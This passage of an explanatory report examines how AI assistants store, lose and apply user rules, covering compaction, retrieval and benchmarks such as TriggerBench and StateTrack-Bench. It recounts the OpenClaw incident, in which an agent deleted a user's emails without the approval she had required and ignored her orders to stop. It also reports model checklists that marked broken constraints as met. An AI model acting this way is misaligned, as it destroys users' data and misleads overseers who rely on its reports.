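Here $C_t$ contains the new notes from the conversation, $L_t$ the notes to delete and $A_t$ their replacements, and Dedup removes duplicates. When the user states the calendar rule on Monday, it goes into $C_t$. If the user later limits the rule to work events, the old note goes into $L_t$ and the narrower one into $A_t$.

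The models missed most of the annotated notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 13.4% of them, and the best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recorded 24.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 96.3% of questions about the conversations when the researchers supplied the correct notes, and 70.4% when it had to rely on notes it had written and retrieved itself. The practical loss is probably smaller than the low recording rates suggest, because the model could still answer most of the questions. A user who types "remember this" also makes it easier for the model to choose what to save. But the questions were the same in both cases, so the 26-point gap came entirely from writing, updating and finding the notes.

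Deleting a remembered rule can take more work than saving it. In Claude, deleting the original conversation leaves the note in place, so the user has to delete the note itself. Gemini's Memory feature draws on past chats, and Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using what it contains. In ChatGPT, users have to delete both the saved memory and the chat, and check their files and connected apps for copies. OpenAI also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces later references without deleting the source.

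In November 2026, Gemini users got a better view of what the assistant remembers. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts remembered details into categories such as work and preferences, lets users edit or remove them, and keeps a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it on a free account outside the country, in a web browser but not in the mobile app.

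### Instruction files and skills

Agents that work on a user's files often read their instructions from a file too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, looks for a text file called CLAUDE.md in the project's main (root) folder. People usually write this file themselves, and the harness loads it when a session starts. Anyone with access can read it in a text editor and delete a rule. An organisation can also install a central file on its employees' machines that the employees cannot exclude.

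Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (June 2026) warns that shared files tend to grow because every team adds instructions and nobody deletes any. Each line then uses tokens in every engineer's sessions, and Claude follows the important instructions less closely. Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines and giving it an owner. A personal preference such as the calendar rule belongs in a separate user-level file, which loads only for that person, in all of their projects.

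Skills use less context by loading most of their text only when needed. A skill is a folder containing a file with a name, a description and a body of instructions, sometimes alongside scripts. Users can write their own skills and edit or delete the files. The harness loads only the name and description at the start of a session, then loads the body when the user invokes the skill with a command or Claude judges that it fits the task.

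A calendar skill might have the description "How to add events to my calendar" and a 40-line body that lists which calendars to search, how to treat tentative holds and how much travel time to allow. The description might use 15 tokens in every session, and the body another 600 in sessions that need the skill. A skill would save nothing for the original ten-word rule, because the description would be almost as long as the rule. Claude might also fail to recognise from the description that booking lunch calls for the skill.

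### Searching old conversations

A rule can also come back without anyone having saved it as a rule, if the harness searches old conversations. In the usual design, a model converts each stored passage into a vector $d$, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the new request into a vector $q$ in the same way. The harness then ranks the passages by the angle between the two:

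$$\mathrm{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The system adds the highest-scoring passages to the context, where the model can use them to write its answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. No passages enter the context until a search runs, but five passages of 300 tokens would then add 1,500 tokens, more than a hundred times the length of the calendar rule.

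On paid plans, Claude can search past chats using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and citations link to the original chats, which the user can delete. Anthropic suggests using it for questions such as "What did we discuss about [topic]?" This suits a user who knows that something is missing. Someone who asks Claude to schedule lunch with Ana has no reason to mention an old conversation, and even if Claude searches, the request may not resemble an earlier instruction about scheduling conflicts closely enough to find it.

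### When the context fills up

A rule can also disappear during a single conversation. Every message and tool result makes the context longer, and a model can read only a limited number of tokens. When the context is nearly full, many harnesses ask a model to summarise the older part of the conversation, a step called compaction. The harness then builds a new context from the general instructions, the summary and usually the last few messages. The model can no longer read what the summary replaced, even if the harness keeps a copy on disk.

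Suppose a user types "Add the conference sessions I signed up for to my calendar, but check for conflicts first and ask me about any clash." The assistant searches the user's email, opens dozens of long confirmations and adds 23 sessions, all in free hours. The context is now almost full, and the harness replaces the conversation with this summary:

> The user wants all the conference sessions they signed up for added to their calendar. The calendar now has 23 of the 41 sessions, covering Monday to Wednesday. The next step is to open the remaining confirmation emails and add the Thursday and Friday sessions.

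The summary is accurate and contains enough to finish the job, but it omits the condition, so the model's next output is a create_event call for two o'clock on Thursday, when the user has a dentist's appointment. No session had clashed before then, so nothing after the first message suggested that the condition mattered, whereas the number of sessions added was obviously useful. A loose paraphrase of the condition could have been just as harmful. If the summary had included "the user cares about conflicts", the model might have checked the calendar and then chosen between the two events without asking.

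Long tasks can go through compaction several times. If each summary keeps the condition with probability $s$, independently of the others, the probability that the condition is still in the context after $n$ compactions is $s^n$. If $s$ were, for illustration, 0.95, that probability would be about 77% after five compactions.

A harness can avoid this risk for text it can reload from elsewhere. Anthropic compares seven ways of instructing Claude Code and describes what happens to each at compaction. The table below covers the five that put the user's text into the main context and adds a rule typed in the conversation for comparison.

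| Where the rule is | When it enters the context | Token cost | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in the conversation | When the user sends it | Its own length | Present only if the summary includes it |
| CLAUDE.md in the root folder | Session start | High | The harness re-reads the file |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | When Claude reads a file in that subfolder | Low | Absent until Claude reads a file there again |
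| Rule file for the whole project | Session start | Medium | The harness adds it again |
| Rule file limited to certain paths | When Claude works on a matching file | Lower, since it loads only when needed | Absent until Claude works on a matching file again |
| Skill | Name and description at the start, body when invoked | Low | Invoked skills return up to a shared token budget, with the oldest dropped first |
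| Output style | Session start, in the system prompt | High | Unchanged |
| Text appended to the system prompt | When the user launches the program | Moderate | Unchanged, but it applies only to that launch |

The harness reads the root file once and then uses a cached copy, which it refreshes after compaction. If a user adds the calendar rule to the file halfway through a session, the harness may not load it until the next compaction or the next session. A skill is less likely than the root file to stay loaded. If the user has invoked many skills and the calendar skill was one of the first, the harness may drop it when the budget runs out.

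Output styles are part of the system prompt, where, according to Anthropic, they carry more weight than any other written instructions except perhaps appended text, which is also there. By default, though, a custom style replaces the instructions that make Claude Code a careful programmer, including the one to run tests before calling a job finished, so it is a poor way to add a single calendar rule.

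The two remaining methods, hooks and subagents, work outside the main context. Hooks are handlers that the harness runs at fixed points, so compaction doesn't affect them. Subagents are separate assistants that Claude delegates side tasks to. Each starts with a fresh context and a prompt that Claude writes for it, and returns only a final message. If the user typed the calendar rule in the main conversation and Claude leaves it out of the prompt, a subagent that books meetings won't see it, even while the rule is still in the main context.

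### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, posted that an AI agent had deleted email from her inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on a Mac mini and that she messaged from her phone. The same arrangement had worked on a test inbox for weeks. She then asked OpenClaw to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

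Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation on his weblog, with a description of the screenshot she posted. The screenshot shows OpenClaw running commands to search the inbox and delete messages in bulk. A comment in one command reads "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands continued, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

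She stopped the deletions by killing all the processes on the machine, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When she confronted OpenClaw afterwards, it acknowledged violating her instruction, apologised, and said it had saved a hard rule in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting.

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it filled the context, and that the agent lost her original instruction when it compacted the conversation. This would explain the weeks of success on the test inbox. If that inbox fit in the context, her instruction stayed there word for word, and the trial never tested what would happen once the conversation was summarised. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that she had become overconfident.

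Another user suggested a different cause, that OpenClaw's instruction files had told it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find. She added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." A leftover instruction and compaction could also have both contributed. The harness would have reloaded the instruction from its file, while her request to wait, which existed only in the conversation, would have survived only if the summary included it.

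Almost everything known about the incident comes from Yue. The screenshot supports her account of the commands and of her attempts to stop them, but the published accounts include neither the summary nor a session log, either of which could confirm that compaction removed the instruction. OpenClaw's apology doesn't confirm it either, because a model can produce a plausible admission from her complaint alone. The extent of the loss is also unclear. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists a single press report and describes only an attempt to delete emails. The date is uncertain too. Goldman's article appeared at 2:33 pm Eastern on the day of the post, so the messages from around 6 pm probably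 date from an earlier day.

Compaction also can't be the whole explanation. Losing an earlier instruction doesn't explain why the orders to stop that Yue typed during the deletions had no effect. The harness may have held her messages until a running task finished, or the model may have received them and carried on, and the screenshot is compatible with both.

If OpenClaw did save the new rule and its harness loads it in later sessions, the rule no longer depends on a summary of the conversation. But it is still text that the model can fail to follow, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the delete command itself now requires Yue's approval.

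## Recognising the moment when a stored rule applies

A model may fail to use the calendar rule even when the rule is in its context word for word. Suppose the user types "put the dentist in for Tuesday at three". The request doesn't mention a calendar, an event or a conflict. The model has to work out that putting the dentist in means adding an event, that an instruction covers adding events, and that this instruction requires a search first. If it calls create_event without searching, the appointment is added even if it conflicts with an existing one.

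A user who suspects the rule has been lost might ask, "What did I tell you about adding events?" The model will probably quote the rule correctly, because the question refers to it directly. That confirms the rule is in the context, but it is weak evidence that the model will apply it to the dentist appointment.

Prospective memory is the psychological term for the ability to carry out an intention when a later cue appears. It differs from retrospective memory, the recall of past information. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) distinguishes time-based intentions, such as taking medication at nine, from event-based ones, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The calendar rule is event-based. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) borrows four phases from psychology: formation, retention, initiation and execution. For the calendar rule, formation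 is the user typing the rule, and retention is the harness storing and reloading it. Initiation is recognising that "put the dentist in" falls under the rule, and execution is calling list_events and using the result.

The assistant may miss the moment when a rule applies and book without checking for clashes, or it may apply the rule when it isn't needed, for instance by warning about a clash that the user has already sorted out. Changes that reduce one kind of error often increase the other.

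### Selecting the rules that bear on a request

Moghe, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions*, split the problem into two steps. Let $u$ be the user's profile, a list of standing instructions, and let $x$ be the conversation up to and including the current request. The model first selects the relevant instructions $z$. It then writes the API calls $y$, which are much the same as tool calls, using a schema $s$ that lists the valid calls and their arguments:

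$$z \sim p(\cdot \mid x, u), \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, z, s)$$

For the dentist appointment, $z$ should include the calendar rule but not a preference for window seats, and $y$ should start with a calendar search for Tuesday at three.

To test this, they built a dataset called NLSI from existing dialogues about flights, films, restaurants and other services. They took preferences that speakers had voiced later in a dialogue and rewrote them as standing instructions. The test set has 2,040 examples, split evenly among six types. An average profile holds about ten instructions, of which about two matter for the request. The table gives GPT-4's results with its best method and with the correct instructions supplied. An answer counts as correct only if every call and argument is right.

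| Type of case | Example or description | GPT-4 selects (%) | Correct instructions supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None applicable | Nothing in the profile bears on the request | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Plain | The user wants a film, and the profile gives a city and a genre | 70.8 | 77.9 |
| Multi-hop | One instruction picks American Airlines, and another picks economy class on that airline | 60.2 | 65.5 |
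| Multiple preferences | The profile names both music and sports, so the model must search for both | 44.7 | 55.8 |
| Multi-domain | A request for places to visit also calls for a hotel search | 14.4 | 30.9 |
| Conflict | The request contradicts the profile and should override it | 34.4 | 70.2 |

Moghe and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the model. In the direct method, which resembles custom instructions, the model reads the whole profile and writes the calls. In the second, it writes out the relevant instructions before the calls, in the same response. In the third, a separate step selects instructions and passes only those to the model that writes the calls. The third method, with an extra pass to pick up missed instructions, had the best overall result, 46.0%, compared with 42.0% for the direct method. When given the correct instructions, GPT-4 got only 58.5% of cases right,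 so selecting them was only part of the difficulty.

These results are from 2023 models and don't indicate what current ones can do, so the differences between the types of case are more useful than the scores themselves. In the conflict cases, supplying the correct instructions doubled the score, presumably because the correct selection leaves out any instructions the request overrides. The calendar rule most resembles the multi-domain cases, where a request for one action triggers another and the two have to share details such as the date. These were the hardest for GPT-4, even when it didn't have to select anything. Selection was easier than it would be in practice, because the irrelevant instructions came from unrelated domains, whereas a real profile might hold five calendar rules, only one of which applies.

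### Speaking up and staying silent

Tests on newer models have concentrated on whether the model acts without a prompt. For Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, the model case is a mishap from 1999, when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma left his cello in the trunk of a taxi. In their version, a user mentions that the cello is in the trunk, talks about other things for a while, and then says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. Each task follows the same pattern:

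$$C \xrightarrow{\;\Theta\;} T \rightarrow A$$

Here $C$ is the constraint, $\Theta$ the distracting turns, $T$ the trigger and $A$ the action the model should take.

TriggerBench, released in June 2026, has 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios. They cover changes of state, deadlines, rules that users set themselves, interrupted tasks and unsafe shortcuts left in code. The conversations average about 16 turns and 2,500 tokens. To check that each scenario was fair, the team had GPT-4.1 solve it with the distracting turns removed. They also gave GPT-4.1 the trigger alone five times, and discarded the scenario if the model could guess the right reminder from common sense.

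Every scenario has a clean version and an overloaded version, which adds another request to the trigger, such as "Oh, by the way, could you recommend a Thai restaurant?" Most also have a control in which the correct response does not mention the constraint. In the cello control, the taxi driver has already reminded the user. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Clean trigger | Overloaded trigger | Silence control |
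|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort, 40,000 tokens | 92.6 | 78.3 | 39.8 |

At high effort, where the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, GPT-5.2 missed fewer than 2% of clean triggers but gave an unnecessary reminder in 56% of the silence controls. A program that issued a reminder every time would score perfectly in the first two columns and zero in the third, so a high score on triggers means little unless the model also stays silent when no reminder is needed. More reasoning helped most when the trigger came with another request, and it barely changed the rate of false alarms.

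Changing the general instructions reduced some errors but increased others. On a sample of 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that false alarms would be heavily penalised. Its score on the silence controls rose from 41.7% to 55.0%, but its score on overloaded triggers fell from 92% to 57%. When they told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant", it caught 88% of clean triggers, up from 60%, but its score on the controls fell from 88.3% to 53.3%.

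For the calendar rule, an unnecessary list_events call takes a moment and the user may never notice it, whereas a missed one can cause a double-booking. A model that errs towards checking therefore suits this rule well, as long as it interrupts the user only when the search finds something.

Most constraints in TriggerBench are remarks, such as where the cello is, and the user never asks for a reminder. The calendar rule is an explicit instruction, which makes it easier to act on. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-4.1 by adding a sentence such as "If I seem to have forgotten about that, please give me a heads-up" to the original remark and changing nothing else. In the scenarios about changes of state, success rose from 57.4% to 100% on clean triggers and from 31.5% to 80.6% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. However, the rate at which the model correctly stayed silent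 fell from 82.4% to 73.2%. A user who types "check my calendar for conflicts before you add an event" can therefore expect the assistant to check more reliably than if they had only mentioned that they keep double-booking themselves.

In the scenarios closest to the calendar rule, users set rules for themselves, such as never spending more than $50 on a takeout order. GPT-4.1 caught 96.2% of clean triggers in these scenarios, even without an explicit request for a reminder. But these triggers usually repeat words from the rule. Only 5% of the rule-trigger pairs share no significant words, compared with more than 94% in the scenarios about changes of state, deadlines and interrupted tasks. "Put the dentist in for Tuesday" shares no significant words with the calendar rule, so the detection rate for that rule is probably lower than 96%.

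The team also ended the same conversations with a direct question, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but the rate at which it gave reminders unprompted fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The rate for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight reasoning model, fell from 96% to 44%. GPT-5.2's much smaller drop at 40,000 tokens suggests that newer models narrow the gap considerably.

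### Rules forgotten during demanding work

A user might ask for the dentist's appointment in the middle of a long tax calculation. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, March 2026) measured how extra work affects compliance with a rule the model can see. Mittal gave three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3) a writing task with a formatting rule, then added trivia questions, maths problems or an article to summarise. Compliance fell in all 18 combinations of model and added work, by between 1 and 20 percentage points.

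Compliance depended heavily on the type of rule. When Mittal added a maths problem, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while all three models continued to follow bans on particular words. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the individual figures are rough. Mittal's explanation is that a ban on commas applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase matters at one moment, hundreds of tokens after the instruction. If that is right, the calendar rule is also vulnerable, since it matters only just before a create_event call.

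Mittal also tested more prominent wording, putting the rule under a heading in capitals and ending the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than with no added work. These prompts also dropped the original writing task, so some of the gain may have come from the models having less to do. A separate experiment, with one to five rules in each prompt, compared matched prompts with and without the final reminder. The reminder raised compliance by an average of only 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model, and lowered it under some conditions.

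Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they inserted a harder task, a competition maths problem, between the constraint and the trigger and kept the model's full reasoning in the context. Qwen3-235B gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but only about 40% of the time after those that took 50,000. Length doesn't fully explain the drop, because among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder 47.1% of the time when it had solved the problem and 37.8% when it had not. The researchers take this as a sign that a hard problem leaves less capacity for earlier constraints, although the experiment doesn't show the mechanism.

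### When a search has to find the rule

So far the rule has been in the model's context. If the harness has to search for it, the model may never see the rule and so may not recognise when it applies. For a request about the dentist, a similarity search might well rank an old conversation about toothache above the calendar rule.

In TriggerBench's deadline scenarios, the average similarity between constraint and trigger was 0.464, slightly below the 0.473 between the constraint and the unrelated turns around it. Similarity therefore gave a search no basis for favouring the constraint. In one conversation about photography, the user mentioned an anniversary toast at 4:45 pm and later, while organising camera files, asked what time it was. All three search-based systems retrieved turns about photography but not the one that mentioned the toast.

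A search that returned six turns found the constraint in 56.6% of the deadline scenarios with clean triggers, but in only 15.4% of those with overloaded triggers, because the extra request shifted the search towards its own subject. One memory system also kept a short block of important facts permanently in the context. By a somewhat looser measure, it had the constraint available in 95.1% of the clean cases and 90.2% of the overloaded ones. Over the whole benchmark, this system raised GPT-4.1's score on overloaded triggers from 36.7% to 53.9%, but lowered its score on the silence controls from 76.8% to 54.7%.

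Groff (2026) argues in *Memory That Looks Forward* that such mismatches are a minority. Groff had a language model write 48 dialogues without tuning the wording to defeat the search, and the constraint ranked in the bottom half of the earlier turns in only 17% to 29% of them. But ranking in the top half is a lenient test. Even in the remaining, easier cases, plain search placed the constraint among the top five results only 55% of the time, so a system that loaded five passages would often miss it.

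Groff's remedy is a ledger of commitments, each with a date or a condition. When the condition holds, the search multiplies the similarity score of the linked passage:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{sim}(q, d)\,(1 + W b)$$

The value of $b$ is 1 for a passage linked to a commitment that is now due and 0 for any other, and $W$ is usually 0.3. A rule with a similarity of 0.40 would then rise to 0.52 and rank above an unrelated passage at 0.50. In the hard cases, the share of constraints that appeared in the top five results rose from zero to 95.5%, but there were only 22 such tasks, and Groff built the ledger from the known answers. The method also still needs something to decide whether the condition holds. Groff's matcher, which looked for keywords and dates, recognised 13 of 16 reworded triggers.

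Other tests also suggest that search is a poor way to deliver rules about behaviour. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran personal agents through 99 sessions with simulated users, whose reactions showed when they wanted the agent to ask, confirm or simply act. Agents with search-based memory were no better at choosing the right behaviour than agents without memory, because the search rarely supplied the relevant preference when the agent had to decide.

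Newer models show a related gap between finding a fact and using it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested systems built on models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, using the histories of 50 real group chats. In one chat, the members had moved a trip from May 1 to April 30, and someone later asked the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. The request contained no hint that the date had changed. On direct questions about the histories, the best memory system scored 0.621, while the same model given the whole conversation scored 0.570. On requests like the reminder, the memory system scored 0.247, while the model with the whole conversation scored 0.431.

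### Acting at the right time

Some instructions call for waiting. PM-Bench, which Liu and Gabriel adapted from a board game that psychologists use to study ageing, takes an agent through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent picks an everyday activity and decides whether any deferred task is now due. The menu mixes real tasks with decoys, users cancel or reschedule some tasks, and some cues appear only if the agent checks a source such as email or the clock. The score combines both kinds of error:

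$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tasks done when due, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of missed tasks. An agent that acted on 18 of 20 due tasks and raised 12 false alarms would score 36/50, or 72%.

Across eight models, agents scored best, averaging 65.1%, when they could decide whether to switch on periodic reminders to check for new information. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with this arrangement. With automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes, agents caught more of the cues that required checking a source, but total false alarms rose from 199 with no reminders to 489, and the average score fell to 57.8%. When the cue was hidden in a source other than the clock, agents caught no more than 17% under any arrangement. A model applying a rule about incoming invitations would have the same difficulty if it had to check for them unprompted,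 but a harness can avoid this by running the model whenever an invitation arrives.

Cancelled tasks also cause false alarms. Bei and colleagues describe a case from PM-Bench in which the user wanted to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems found the note as soon as something related came up and proposed the call before it was due. One of them proposed it again after the user had cancelled it, when the note was still relevant but the call was no longer due.

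Their own system, Pro-Memory, keeps a list of pending intentions, each with a goal, an optional condition and a label for whether it applies once or repeatedly. At each step, a model compares the intention's history with the latest observation and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks done on time rose from 43% without a memory system to 70%, and false alarms fell from 22.5 to 10 per hundred steps. Part of this improvement may come from feedback, since the Claude versions also received the scorer's verdicts after each simulated day. With GPT-4o, which ran without that feedback, Pro-Memory was only slightly ahead of the best rival system on the combined score, at 70.1% to 69.1%.

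Pro-Memory drops a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, and disabling this step increased false alarms. The calendar rule, however, must stay active after each use. If the system labelled it as a one-off, the assistant would check for conflicts before booking lunch with Ana, then book the dentist without checking.

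## Keeping to rules as conversations and rule lists grow

An assistant that checks the calendar before the first booking in a conversation may skip the check before the tenth. By then the conversation is longer, and the user may have added other rules or changed their mind about old ones.

The calendar rule can fail in three ways over a long period of use. The model can lose the rule, for instance when a summary omits it at compaction. The model can have the rule in its context and repeat it correctly when asked, but still book the dentist without checking. Or the model can keep following the rule after the user has withdrawn it. Reloading the text fixes only the first failure. It may do little when the model can already recite the rule, and it does harm when the user has withdrawn it.

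### Rules the model can recite but doesn't follow

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces StateTrack-Bench, which is designed to distinguish rules a model has forgotten from rules it remembers but doesn't follow. The user first states a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points or never recommending a product that costs more than $50. Several turns on related subjects follow without repeating the rule. The researchers then continue two separate copies of the conversation. In one, they make an ordinary request and check whether the response follows the rule. In the other, they ask the model to list its current instructions. Because the copies are separate, this question can't remind the model of the rule before it answers the request.

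For conversation $i$, let $b_i$ be 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the model restates the rule correctly. Over $N$ conversations, the rate of recall without compliance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i = 1 \text{ and } b_i = 0\,]$$

Each of seven models answered 125 requests, spread over conversations of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 turns. In the main test, the recall question came only after failed responses.

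| Model | Passed, all lengths (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 12 (%) | Failures | Failures where the model restated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 96 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0 | 92 | 96 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.2 | 92 | 96 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 100 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4 | 92 | 88 | 12 | 10 |
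| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 64 | 54 | 47 | 43 |

The models could restate the rule in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%). These 70 cases make up 8.0% of all 875 requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for more than half of the 79 failures, but without it, the models could still restate the rule in 84.4% of the remaining failures.

These figures probably overstate how often the models broke a rule they could recite. A response passed only if it also answered the request properly, so three bullet points that missed the question counted as a failure. In a smaller check of 70 responses, Zhu and Yuan scored the two requirements separately. Of the 30 responses that failed overall, 17 had followed the rule. The recall results from the two tests are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro restated the rule in 43 of 47 failures in the main test, but in none of its ten conversations in the smaller check. Claude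 Sonnet 4.6 restated it in one of ten, and in one case it followed the rule but refused to state it.

A follow-up with rules that a program could check gives cleaner evidence. It left out Gemini and ran the other six models for up to 50 turns. At turn 50 the models restated every numerical rule correctly but followed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something in the response while writing it. The calendar rule doesn't require counting, so this weakness shouldn't affect it.

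Repeated requests for improvements may be a more important cause of broken rules for ordinary users. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints. Over six turns, a simulated user made requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". In forked copies of the conversations, the models restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy. Yet many final proposals stretched or broke a constraint that the model had just restated. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

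Opus graded most of these departures as stretches rather than outright violations, and the graders disagreed enough to make the exact rates unreliable. But human raters found at least one violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single response.

The models' own reports did not help find the departures. The prompts asked each model to end with a checklist of the constraints. Checklists from five commercial models included 229 constraints that the proposals had stretched or broken, but marked 223 as met and flagged none. A user who wants to know whether the assistant checked the calendar should therefore look for the list_events call rather than rely on the assistant's answer.

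### Whether compliance falls with length

In StateTrack-Bench, most models followed instructions about as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones. Averaged over the seven models, the share of responses that passed was 90.9% at turn 3, 91.9% at turn 5, 90.7% at turn 7, 91.4% at turn 10 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini fell by ten points, while no other model fell by more than four and three improved by four. Each model answered only 25 requests at each length, so a single response is worth four points and the test could easily have missed a small decline.

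Twelve turns is also a short conversation. In a pilot with 40 longer conversations, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 100% to 95%. But in the follow-up with program-checked rules, GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both lengths.

The best evidence for a general decline comes from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns using rules from real chats, such as a demand that all responses be snarky. When the user gave one rule at the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The 63% drop partly reflects the number of rules, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three.

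Some of the decline could also come from lost rules, since the software dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context. That can't explain the 27% fall in accuracy in another test, where the user kept adding and replacing rules but every current rule was at most 15 turns old. However, ten of the eleven models were open-weight, and several of those were small. The accuracy of the best performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by no more than 12% with a single rule.

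The user's requests during the conversation also affect adherence. When Kruthof had the user type only "Continue" for the same number of turns, adherence was about a third of a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than when the user pressed for improvements. The longest of these conversations filled only 6.3% of the model's context, so a lack of space didn't cause the lower adherence.

Compliance may also depend on the kind of rule, but the evidence conflicts. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, describes an experiment by Gamage in which an agent's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, though it still performed every required action. If so, the calendar rule might hold up well, because it requires an action. In Mittal's experiments with added work, however, bans on particular words held up best.

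These results suggest that strong recent models usually follow one simple rule for a dozen turns, but that some break it by the fiftieth. A user who starts a new conversation for each booking largely avoids the problem if the harness reloads the rule each time.

### Rules the user has withdrawn

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, describes a coding assistant whose user asks for an extra function called audit_log in every solution and later withdraws the request. In what Zhu calls relapse, the assistant still writes the function several turns later, occasionally next to a comment saying that the function has been removed.

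Varshney and Yadav measure relapse in conversations built from three kinds of edit. "Keep it under 100 words" adds a rule, "make that 80" amends it, and "forget the word limit" revokes it. After turn $t$, let $A_t$ be the set of rules in force and $R_t$ the set of rules the user has revoked or replaced. For a response $y_t$,

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{|\{c \in A_t : y_t \text{ satisfies } c\}|}{|A_t|}, \qquad \text{relapse} = \frac{|\{c \in R_t : y_t \text{ satisfies } c\}|}{|R_t|}$$

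Relapse is measured only on rules that ordinary responses satisfy by chance at most 10% of the time. A withdrawn ban on a common word wouldn't qualify, because most responses avoid the word anyway.

The persistence of an untrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. The number of rules also grew to as many as three during these conversations, so length alone may not explain the fall. Relapse stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at every turn after an edit. Zhu also found that it began as soon as the user withdrew the rule and did not grow over later turns.

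The relapse rate did grow with the number of rules. In Zhu's coding tasks, where each rule required one more empty function, Qwen3-8B's relapse rate was 0.011 with two rules, 0.238 with five and 0.403 with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 responses each. A current commercial assistant is therefore much less likely to relapse than these small models, at least with rules this simple.

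Asking a model to keep its own list of current rules can make it follow them less reliably. When Varshney and Yadav had the untrained Llama model write such a list before each response, persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587 and relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162. The lists were correct only 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others from the content of the task, and never recorded that a rule had been withdrawn.

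The table shows the results when the researchers supplied a correct list instead, and when they trained the model. They come from 300 conversations that include six kinds of rule absent from training.

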